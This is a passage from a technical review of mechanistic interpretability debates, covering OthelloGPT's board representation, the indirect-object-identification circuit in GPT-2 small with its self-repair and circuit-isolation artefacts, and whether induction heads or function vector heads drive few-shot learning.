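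| Next to play | "Mine" | "Yours" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | black | white |
| White | white | black |

This is the XOR pattern again. A probe for black discs would have to count "mine" as evidence for black on Black's turns and against it on White's, which no single weighted sum can do. A nonlinear probe can do this by combining ownership with the turn, so the new account explains both earlier results.

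It also roughly predicts the linear probes' poor accuracy on colours. On average over a game, about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time. The best linear probe for colours reached about 80% in the original study and 75% in the later one. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, accuracy rose to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% for nonlinear probes on colours.

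If each square has a fixed direction in the residual stream that represents "mine", later layers can read it with a weighted sum. Adding that direction to the activations should therefore flip an opponent's disc on that square in any board position, without a separate search each time. The same vector should make the disc black on Black's turn and white on White's. If the network stored colours nonlinearly, the change needed to flip a disc would vary between positions, and a fixed vector would usually fail.

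Nanda and colleagues tested this on 1,000 cases, adding the vector at every layer. The table gives the average number of errors per case.

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient search with nonlinear probe | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The success of vector addition matters more than the small difference between 0.12 and 0.10, because the nonlinear account gave no reason to expect vector addition to work. The success of the gradient search can't separate the two accounts, since a search can find an effective change under either. Researchers who use an edit to test how a network encodes something, including a fact in a language model, should work out the edit from the proposed encoding before they see which changes succeed.

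Erasing a disc is a hard test because it creates an impossible board. Every move adds exactly one disc, so the edited board has one too few for the number of moves played. The network still predicted the moves that would be legal on that board.

Vector addition had much less effect when applied at too few layers, perhaps because later layers recover the old state from information written earlier, or because the network partly compensates for the edit. Other evidence also fits the "mine" and "yours" account. Some attention heads attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that the latest move has flipped. Subtracting it for one flipped disc reduced errors, measured against the altered board, from 1.69 to 0.49 per case.

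Baldwin's student report, *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations* (2024), recreated the linear probes and reports nearly perfect edits using the probes' directions. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), other researchers have found linear representations of the board even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) accepts that the encoding is linear but points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, a structure that separate probes miss.

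This dispute is settled in favour of the linear encoding. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both the paper that described the board encoding as nonlinear and the paper that replaced that description. The later paper is presented as an addition to the first, which is fair, since the evidence that the network uses a board representation still holds.

### One procedure or many local rules

The fact that the network stores a board doesn't show how it computes the board from the moves, or legal moves from the board. It could apply the same rule for trapping discs everywhere, or it could have learned thousands of separate rules, each covering a few squares and some only approximately correct. The edits can't distinguish these possibilities, because local rules that read the stored squares would respond to an edit in the same way as a single general rule.

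Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the full board first became correct with the layer where the legal moves did. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make each legal move possible. Late in a game most empty squares are legal, so a cruder method may be enough to predict the moves. But editing the network's stored board still changed its predictions late in the game, with 0.11 errors per case compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for legal moves.

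The 2024 blog post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, by jylin04 and colleagues, made the fuller case for local rules. One neuron in the network's second layer follows a rule about the adjacent squares A4 to D4. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the player who just moved. This is correct when the new disc has trapped a line ending at D4. But the move may have been legal because of a different line, leaving the discs at B4 and C4 with the other player. The neuron still fires in that case, and the network needs more layers to reach the correct board. The rule does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

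The post also examined the second step, from board to moves. Of the 1,036 disc arrangements that can make a move legal, neurons in three of the later layers detected 75.2% almost perfectly. Each of these neurons responds only to arrangements that allow one particular move. Ablating such neurons lowered the probability of their move by an average of only 1.5% in the middle layers, but raised it by 15% in the last layer. The last-layer neurons therefore seem to lower the probabilities of legal moves, perhaps to keep them even, as random training games require.

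The neuron with the faulty rule is better evidence for the bag of heuristics than the neurons with accurate rules. A transformer that applied one general rule would still need to check it at every square, and could naturally use separate neurons for separate squares. A rule that misfires and is then outweighed by others is harder to explain as part of a single procedure. But jylin04 and colleagues studied only a few such rules in detail, and they say they can't rule out a compact algorithm running alongside them.

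The architecture also prevents the network from updating the previous board after each move, as a person would. The network finishes computing a board only in its later layers, and the early layers can't use those results at the next move. Nanda and colleagues point out that carrying the board forward one move at a time would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and the network has eight. One commenter on the blog post argued that a collection of heuristics may be close to the best this architecture can do. If so, finding such a collection doesn't show that the network failed to learn something better.

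Local rules can also be systematic. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a post based on a bachelor's thesis, describes flips with rules that all have the same form. Each rule covers one square, one direction, and a specific number of discs to be flipped before the line reaches one of the other player's discs. A complete set of these local rules would be coherent.

### Does the network behave as if it has one board?

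In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested coherence using only a model's outputs. They first showed why a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the board. In a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program that picked columns at random, with no record of the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

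Their tests compare whole continuations instead of single moves. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board, and the distinction test checks whether it allows different continuations after two openings that lead to different boards. For distinction, precision is the share of differences in the network's continuations that also exist under Othello's rules, and recall is the share of differences under the rules that the network reproduces.

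| Network | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Li and colleagues trained both of these networks, so the result depends heavily on the training games. But the compression score may underrate the championship network. It learned to predict human choices, and players who reach the same position by different routes may tend to continue differently. A network that tracked the board perfectly could learn those differences and score poorly as a result.

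A second test avoids this problem because it checks only whether moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues let each network play, but sometimes replaced its chosen move with a random legal one. When they replaced 1% of moves, the championship network completed 66% of its games without an illegal move. At that rate, a 60-move game has about a 45% chance of containing any replacement, so the network probably failed in most of the games that had one. When they replaced 10% of moves, it completed only 5% of its games. The synthetic network completed at least 97%, even when they replaced half its moves. Results were similar when the replacement was the legal move that each network ranked lowest.

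This tests the championship network on shifted positions, because random moves lead to boards that experts rarely produce. The network's failure counts against it having a coherent model of the board. The test is much weaker for the synthetic network, which was trained on games of random legal moves.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network uses the board when it learns a new task. They trained new Othello networks, gave every board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, and trained each network further on 100 labeled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to openings that reach the same board, and should not consistently give matching labels to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second.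 The same transformer without any Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello did not improve either score.

The networks tended to group together different boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, many of the incorrect boards still had the correct legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks often recover just enough of the board to predict the next move, and they cite the bag-of-heuristics post as support.

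The 2025 result is compatible with the synthetic network's good scores from 2024. The earlier tests measured what a trained network outputs, while the later one measured what it learns from further training. An accurate board in the middle layers might go unused in further training because features tied to legal moves are easier to reuse. The new networks may also have been less capable than the original. The paper reports their rate of legal top predictions as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another. The lower figure would be far below the original network's 99.99%.

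Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout and similar board features across models, which they call considerably stronger evidence that the models learn the board. But both sides expect an accurate board, so the result is weak evidence about how the models compute it.

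### Where the two sides should disagree

The two explanations make different predictions about unusual positions. If the network applies one procedure everywhere, an arrangement it handles well in one part of the board should be about as easy for it in another, even where that arrangement is rare. If it relies on local rules, errors should cluster in positions where several rules misfire together or where no neuron detects a rare arrangement. Someone who knew the rules could construct such positions in advance.

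The misfiring neuron passes a small version of this test, because the network's internal board takes longer to become correct in exactly the positions where the neuron's rule is wrong, though the final predictions are usually still correct. jylin04 and colleagues proposed checking whether the network's rare illegal predictions come from unusual cases that its heuristics handle badly, but left this for later work. The unreachable boards of 2022 don't substitute for this check, because both explanations predict success on them. The replaced moves of 2024 don't either, because they were ordinary for the synthetic network.

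Two papers from 2026 offer ways to run the missing test. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* proposes checking such models with adversarial sequences, without the probability thresholds that earlier tests needed to decide which moves a model accepts. *MetaOthello* trains networks of nearly the original design on single variants of Othello or on mixtures of them, and its networks and probes are public. Researchers could use them to find out whether a network that learns two games shares rules between the games or keeps a separate set for each.

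These results narrow the third dispute. Local rules account for at least part of the synthetic network's computation, and the championship network showed no coherent board in any of these tests. It is still unknown whether the synthetic network's rules form a complete procedure or leave gaps that random games almost never expose.

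## Choosing the right name in a sentence: prompts on which the described algorithm should fail

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, is the one used in the search for multiple circuits. GPT-2 small almost always gets it right. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how the model does this, describing a three-step algorithm and a circuit of 26 attention heads that carries it out.

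The algorithm cannot choose a name when both names appear twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested such sentences and found that the model still favoured the right name, and that the extracted circuit favoured it more strongly than the full model did. Unlike the earlier disputes between rival algorithms, this one concerns a single explanation and whether the fault lies in the algorithm, the list of attention heads or the way researchers isolated the circuit.

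### Three steps and seven classes of head

Wang and colleagues' algorithm works as follows.

1. Find every name so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They traced the computation backwards from the output and sorted the heads they found into classes. In the order in which the model uses them, the main ones are:

- Previous-token heads copy information about John to the word after his first mention.
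- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and attend to the first. They record that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.
- Induction heads make the same record by another route, attending from the second "John" to the word after the first.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) act at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the record, and steer later heads away from John.
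- Name-mover heads also act at "to". They attend to Mary and raise the logit of the name they attend to.
- Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they protect the model from being confidently wrong.

The seventh class, backup name movers, came out of a later experiment.

The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position where the repeated name first appeared, and the name movers then attend less to whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences and measured the logit difference, Mary's logit minus John's, which is normally 3.55. It fell to 1.77 when they reversed only the information about which name was repeated, and to −0.99 when they reversed only the information about where that name first appeared, so the model then preferred John.

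To isolate the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, averaging over similar sentences with three different names. Because no name is repeated in those sentences, the averages preserve the grammar but not the repetition that identifies the right name. The isolated circuit retained 87% of the full model's logit difference.

### Repeating the correct name

If the model finds the answer by detecting repeated names, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. As a control, they inserted a similar sentence about John.

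| Inserted sentence | Logit difference | Prompts on which the model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| About John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| About Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control rules out the explanation that any extra sentence would distract the model. Accuracy fell, as the algorithm implies it should, but by less than the algorithm implies. A model that relied only on repetition would have to guess between two repeated names and would be wrong about half the time. GPT-2 small was still right on more than three-quarters of the prompts, so it must also use some other clue.

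Wang and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why these prompts work, and that someone could have found them without knowing the circuit. They also noticed that on these prompts the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that never arises in the sentences they used to find the circuit.

### Knocking out the name movers

The circuit as first described had three name movers producing the answer. Removing all three should have ruined the model's performance, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Wang and colleagues picked the eight heads with the largest effect after the knock-out, using a cut-off they call arbitrary, and added them to the circuit as backup name movers. Only four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. The negative name movers also changed, and one began to contribute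 to the correct answer.

This prediction about the components failed, but the failure doesn't count against the algorithm, since the backup heads also output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

The phenomenon, now called self-repair, is common. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families on ordinary text, and on some prompts the repair more than made up for the loss. Part of the repair came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream when one contribution disappears. In the name task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes the repair to two changes in attention. When the name movers are removed, backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it more strongly,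 while negative heads attend less to it and suppress it less.

Could anyone have predicted the backups before the knock-out? Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tried to find the eight heads with several scoring methods. The best standard score measured on the intact model separated them from other heads with an AUROC of 0.665. Scoring each head by how much its own removal matters before and after the name movers are gone raised this to 0.941. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC was about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these name movers in particular. (In their set-up, removing the name movers cost about 11% of the logit difference instead of 5%.)

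Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the name movers fail. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating parts always respond to the strength of the main signal, so an ablation reveals this response rather than switching it on. The two accounts predict the same result when the signal is removed completely, but different results when it is removed partially. Dormant backups should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, whereas backups that always respond should change steadily as it weakens.

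An invented example shows why the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a head contributes 0.30 − 0.25λ to the right answer, where λ is the strength of the main signal and 1 is normal. The head contributes 0.05 at normal strength, so it looks inactive. It contributes 0.175 at half strength and 0.30 when the signal is removed. A researcher who tested only normal strength and no signal would think that removing the signal had activated the head.

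Ahmad and colleagues ran the graded test mainly on four larger language models judging whether statements are true or false. They fitted a straight line to each component's contribution at three signal strengths, and the lines predicted its contribution at two intermediate strengths fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). They acknowledge that other smooth curves could also fit, but a sudden switch would not. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, the contributions of seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven heads contributed more to the right answer as the main signal weakened. This favours the standing response for those seven heads but does not explain the other three.

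### Both names repeated

Nainani and colleagues tested the full model and the original circuit on two variants of the original prompts, with 200 prompts of each kind. DoubleIO prompts (IO stands for indirect object) add a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before the final clause, so both names occur twice. TripleIO prompts add a second sentence, such as "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs three times and John twice.

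| Prompts | Logit difference: full model | Logit difference: original circuit | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The full model gets worse with each extra mention of Mary but still gives her name the higher logit on average. Nainani and colleagues report that it picks the right name about 89% of the time on DoubleIO prompts. That figure matches the probability implied by the average logit difference, 1/(1 + e^−2.12) ≈ 0.89, so it is probably not the share of prompts the model got right and shouldn't be compared with the 23.4% error rate from 2022.

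They also say that on TripleIO prompts the algorithm should output John, because it suppresses the most frequent name. The algorithm as Wang and colleagues stated it discards every repeated name without comparing frequencies, which leaves no name to output for either variant. In both cases, though, it doesn't predict the preference for Mary that both the model and the circuit show.

The circuit is the bigger puzzle, since on TripleIO prompts it was nearly perfect while the model struggled.

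### S2 Hacking

Nainani and colleagues attributed the circuit's success to how it had been isolated. In the original sentences, only the subject's name is repeated. Paths into the duplicate-token heads from words other than its second mention (S2) therefore made little difference, and Wang and colleagues left them out of the circuit. When the isolated circuit is run, averages replace those paths.

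On a DoubleIO prompt, this removes the evidence that Mary is repeated and keeps the evidence that John is. The S-inhibition heads then suppress John every time, and the name movers output Mary. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking. It depends on information the model doesn't have, because a researcher has to mark which word is S2 to run the circuit. When two names are repeated, marking the subject's second mention in effect marks the wrong answer.

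The effect is clearest in head 8.6, an S-inhibition head (head 6 in layer 8, counting both from zero). In the full model, it divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John", so it partly suppresses the right answer. In the isolated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary". One duplicate-token head and two induction heads, which act earlier, show the same shift, so they probably cause it in head 8.6.

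Most other heads in the circuit behave as they do on the original prompts. This is some evidence for the roles that Wang and colleagues gave them, but it also shows how a circuit can misrepresent the model even when each head's description seems correct when checked individually.

### How the model chooses between repeated names

The full model has no such help, so something else must lead it to favour Mary. Nainani and colleagues repeated the original search for important heads on the new prompts and found the same 26. The search added only paths from the extra mentions of Mary, 10 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. These paths cause the S-inhibition heads to suppress Mary, which makes the circuit worse at the task and more like the model. The circuit's logit difference fell to 1.62 on DoubleIO prompts and 0.97 on TripleIO prompts, or 77% and 79% of the model's.

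Part of the model's remaining success comes from S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9, which, unlike head 8.6, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model. It is unclear why. Nainani and colleagues point to head 2.2, a previous-token head that favours whichever name came first in the sentence, and both the model and the new circuit do better when Mary is named first. But that preference should hurt when John comes first about as much as it helps when Mary does, so it can explain why performance depends on name order but not why the model favours Mary on average.

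The heads may rely on recency, since John is the last name before the blank in all these prompts and a head that suppressed the most recent repeated name would usually be right. They may instead rely on grammar, since John is always the subject of the last clause. Ending the prompt with "John, who had known Mary for years, gave a drink to" would distinguish these explanations, because Mary is then the most recent name and John is still the subject. If the heads rely on recency, the model should shift towards John.

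### Does the circuit carry over to new prompts?

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises well, because all its heads reappear in the new circuits. Two papers from 2026 complicate this.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt, recording both the heads involved and the signals that determine where each head attends. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first. Name mover 9.9 appears in both groups but receives very different signals. When John comes first, several heads mark Mary as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 attends to that mark. When Mary comes first, its attention depends on vaguer cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues treat them only as suggestive.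 Still, two circuits can share every head and find the name in different ways, so Nainani and colleagues' 100% overlap in heads doesn't show that the computation stays the same.

The second-item mark could help the model cope with repeated names, because it needn't depend on repetition. But if it were the main reason the model copes, the model should do better on DoubleIO prompts when John comes first, and Nainani and colleagues found that it does worse.

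The model's rare mistakes on ordinary prompts are another test. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) collected 884 of them from 100,000 prompts. With mean ablation, the original circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the errors, the circuit gave the right answer, much as it does on DoubleIO prompts. With resample ablation, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%.

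They then searched for missing parts and restored 63 head outputs at particular positions in the sentence. On new prompts with 225 errors, this raised the share of errors reproduced from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Similar random additions reproduced at most 41% of the errors. A simple bias towards the subject's name reproduced only 20%, so the restored parts do more than make the circuit wrong more often.

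Many of the 137 recovered errors depended on which object was being given, information the three-step algorithm does not use. Zhang and colleagues replaced what the restored heads had read from the object word with the corresponding information for "snack", which restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. Much of the effect passed through the S-inhibition heads, which were in the original circuit but had been missing some of their inputs.

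Wang and colleagues had their own evidence that the list was incomplete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results, which should match if the list is complete. For some sets of heads found by a deliberate search, the results differed by as much as 87% of the original logit difference.

### What failed

The three-step algorithm describes how the model usually reaches the answer on the original prompts, but it is wrong as a complete account of the model. The drop in accuracy when Mary is repeated confirms that detecting repeats matters. The list of heads has held up better, because those heads keep working on the new prompts, but it leaves out inputs that determine many of the model's errors. The method of isolating the circuit failed most clearly, because it removed exactly the information that makes the new prompts hard. A researcher who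 tested only the isolated circuit would have concluded that GPT-2 small handles repeated names almost perfectly.

GPT-2 small chooses a name partly by detecting and suppressing the repeated one, but how it chooses when both names are repeated is still unknown.

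## Learning from examples in the prompt: induction heads or function vector heads

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model answers "Cairo". This is called few-shot learning, and it is one form of what researchers call in-context learning. Researchers have credited it to two kinds of attention head: induction heads, which find and copy repeated patterns, and function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed each kind while sparing the other and found that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function vector heads. Induction heads mattered more for another measure that earlier researchers had also called in-context learning.

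### Copying a pattern or representing a task

An induction head completes a sequence such as A B … A with B. It uses a previous-token head, as in the name circuit, to attend to the token that followed the earlier A, and then raises that token's logit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that such heads might account for most in-context learning in large models.

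At the final colon, a head that copies literally would find the earlier colons and promote "Athens" and "Beijing", neither of which is the capital of Egypt. The hypothesis therefore includes a fuzzy version of copying, in which the current token and the predicted one need only be similar to the earlier pair. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their literal copying of random tokens, then gave examples in which the same heads seemed to do something more abstract.

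*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) described the rival mechanism. A function vector is the sum of certain heads' average outputs over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. Adding it to the model's activations on a prompt with no useful examples makes the model perform the task. Todd and colleagues argue that the vector refers to a function, because its effects go beyond promoting a set of words or shifting one word's representation by a fixed amount. The vector has almost no effect when added in late layers, presumably because too few layers remain to carry out the task.

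### Why the early evidence suited both

Olsson and colleagues compared the model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, rather than measuring few-shot accuracy. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. Yin and Steinhardt call the drop in loss between the two positions the token-loss difference. A value of 0.4, for example, means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49).

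In the 34 transformers that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, just as this measure of in-context learning improved. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the measure improved. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues called their evidence correlational. They also noted that "in-context learning" had two meanings, and chose the loss measure because it didn't depend on which tasks were chosen.

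A difference in measures can't explain all the early evidence for induction heads. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested few-shot performance in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing a small share of the induction heads lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%. But some of the heads they removed might also have carried function vectors.

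### Removing one kind and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They gave every attention head two scores.

- For the induction score, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention the head gave to the token that induction would copy.
- For the function vector score, they averaged the head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted the average output, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

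They classed the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads, and the top 2% by function vector score as function vector heads. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The scores were still correlated, and in most models the function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, that means ranks of about 50 to 100. Removing the top 100 heads by induction score would therefore remove many of the function vector heads, but removing only the top 20 would miss most of them.

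Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores while keeping the top 2% of function vector heads, then did the reverse. The first ablation should seriously impair few-shot learning if induction heads drive it, and the second should if function vector heads do. They mean-ablated 1% to 20% of heads and compared the results with those from removing random heads. They tested the model on 19 tasks, separate from the 26 they had used to find the function vector heads.

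| Model size | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | Similar for both kinds | Neither kind clearly worse to lose than random heads |
| 345 million to 1 billion | Larger for function vector heads | Generally larger for induction heads |
| Over 1 billion | Large for function vector heads; for induction heads, about the same as for random heads | Larger for induction heads, but by a shrinking margin |

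Yin and Steinhardt plot the accuracy changes without printing their values, so the trend with size is clearer than the exact amounts. When they removed induction heads, including any that were also function vector heads, accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. As they removed more heads, the drop approached the one caused by removing function vector heads. This reproduces the earlier evidence for induction heads and explains it by the overlap between the two kinds of heads.

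The result for the 70-million-parameter model is hard to interpret because its function vector scores were very low. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the model may be too small to develop function vector heads. If so, the comparison is between induction heads and heads that barely qualify as function vector heads.

The test also favours function vector heads because they are chosen by how much they improve answers to few-shot prompts, which makes them likely to matter for few-shot accuracy. Induction heads are chosen only by where they attend in random text. Using separate tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. A fairer comparison would choose induction heads by how much each one contributes to copying.

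The ablation spares the overlapping heads, so if one of them both copies and carries a function vector, the experiment can't show which of the two makes it useful. Removing induction heads might also have a small effect partly because other heads compensate, as they do when the name movers in GPT-2 small are removed.

The result also doesn't rule out fuzzy induction, since a head that matches similar tokens could score low on a test with random ones. On their project page, Şahin and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, which found separate "concept induction" circuits that matter more than literal ones for tasks such as translation. Yin and Steinhardt's test does count against the claim that heads identified by literal copying drive few-shot learning in larger models.

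### Do function vector heads begin as induction heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function vector scores rose. None of the final induction heads had earlier been function vector heads.

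They offer two conjectures. The first is that induction is a stepping stone, and that a head learns to copy, then replaces copying with the more effective mechanism. This doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is that function vector heads combine induction with something else, and that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. But removing function vector heads with low induction scores still does substantial damage, which is hard to explain if induction is essential to what they do.

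Few-shot accuracy began to rise about when induction heads appeared, and long before function vector heads did. This could mean that induction heads produce the first improvement, or only that several abilities develop at the same stage of training. Yin and Steinhardt suggested suppressing induction heads during training to see what happens to function vector heads.

### Training a model with less reason to copy

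Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text, but for one they ignored the loss on any token that the model could have predicted by copying from an earlier matching pair. For example, if "Harry Potter" has already appeared, they ignored the loss on "Potter" when it follows "Harry" again. This rule, which they call HAPAX, excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

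They distinguished abstractive tasks, such as naming capitals, from extractive tasks, where the answer is in the prompt, such as choosing the first of three listed words. They also tested abstractive tasks with the correct answer left out of the examples, because a model can do well on tasks with few possible answers by repeating one it has just seen.

| Measure | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
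| Heads that ever scored over 80% on matching repeated tokens | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Choosing the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| 34 abstractive tasks, ordinary examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 34 abstractive tasks, correct answer absent from examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Reducing the incentive to copy thus greatly reduced copying but hardly changed average accuracy on ordinary abstractive prompts. A control run shows that the choice of excluded tokens caused the loss of copying. After 5,000 steps, a model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training and 13.3% for HAPAX.

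The HAPAX model leads in the last row partly because the test penalizes copying. When the task is to judge whether a text is positive or negative, leaving out the correct answer means that all five examples have the opposite one. The ordinary model's accuracy on this task fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, presumably because it repeated the answer in the examples. Forming the past tense is a better comparison, because leaving out the correct answer did not change either model's score. The HAPAX model scored 78.2% on that task and the ordinary model 55.3%.

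Function vector heads still developed under HAPAX and still mattered for abstractive tasks. This is strong evidence that a model doesn't need the sudden surge of induction heads before it can develop function vector heads. Abstractive ability also began to appear at about the same time in both models, so the surge probably doesn't start it.

A weaker form of the stepping-stone conjecture remains possible, because HAPAX did not eliminate copying. The model retained about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy at repeating random sequences, and even weak induction might help other heads develop. A stricter version of the rule, which also excluded near-repeats, reduced copying by 89%. The average accuracy of the model trained under it fell to 10.9% on abstractive tasks, or 12.8% with the correct answer absent. But the stricter rule ignored more than half of the tokens, so the decline may come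 from losing other useful training signal. The main runs also stopped at step 19,900, not long after the stage at which function vector heads appeared in Yin and Steinhardt's models.

The two main models started from the same weights, so they can be compared head by head. If an induction phase helps a head become a function vector head, the heads that go through one in the ordinary model should become weaker function vector heads under HAPAX. Heads that never go through one should be less affected.

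Şahin and colleagues also examined the loss measure from 2022. Over all tokens, the token-loss difference jumped in the ordinary model and worsened during training in the HAPAX model. When they counted only tokens that copying can't predict, the jump disappeared and the two models didn't differ significantly. The sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues linked to induction heads therefore seems to have been mostly an improvement in copying.

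### Changing the task or the ablation

Induction heads remain important on tasks where the context contains the pattern to continue. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all the induction heads in three models that were predicting synthetic token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then performed at chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model got much worse. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

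Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. They added short random sequences, each followed by an exact or reversed copy, to some of the training text. This increased induction-head activity without consistently improving few-shot performance. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on the best of three mixtures averaged 24.3 on standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for the model trained on ordinary text alone. Training on ordinary text alone gave the best results on simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list.

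Yet Sabry and Belz found that removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads, which seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. The way Sabry and Belz chose the heads may explain the difference. Their models have 12 to 24 heads per layer, so 2% of a layer is less than one head, and they must have removed at least one from every layer, even where none was a strong induction head. Some of the removed heads may well have been function vector heads, since these tend to have fairly high induction scores. Repeating the ablation while sparing function vector heads would show whether the results conflict. Yin and Steinhardt also found that removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads in models above a certain size, and Sabry and Belz's models are all at or below that size.

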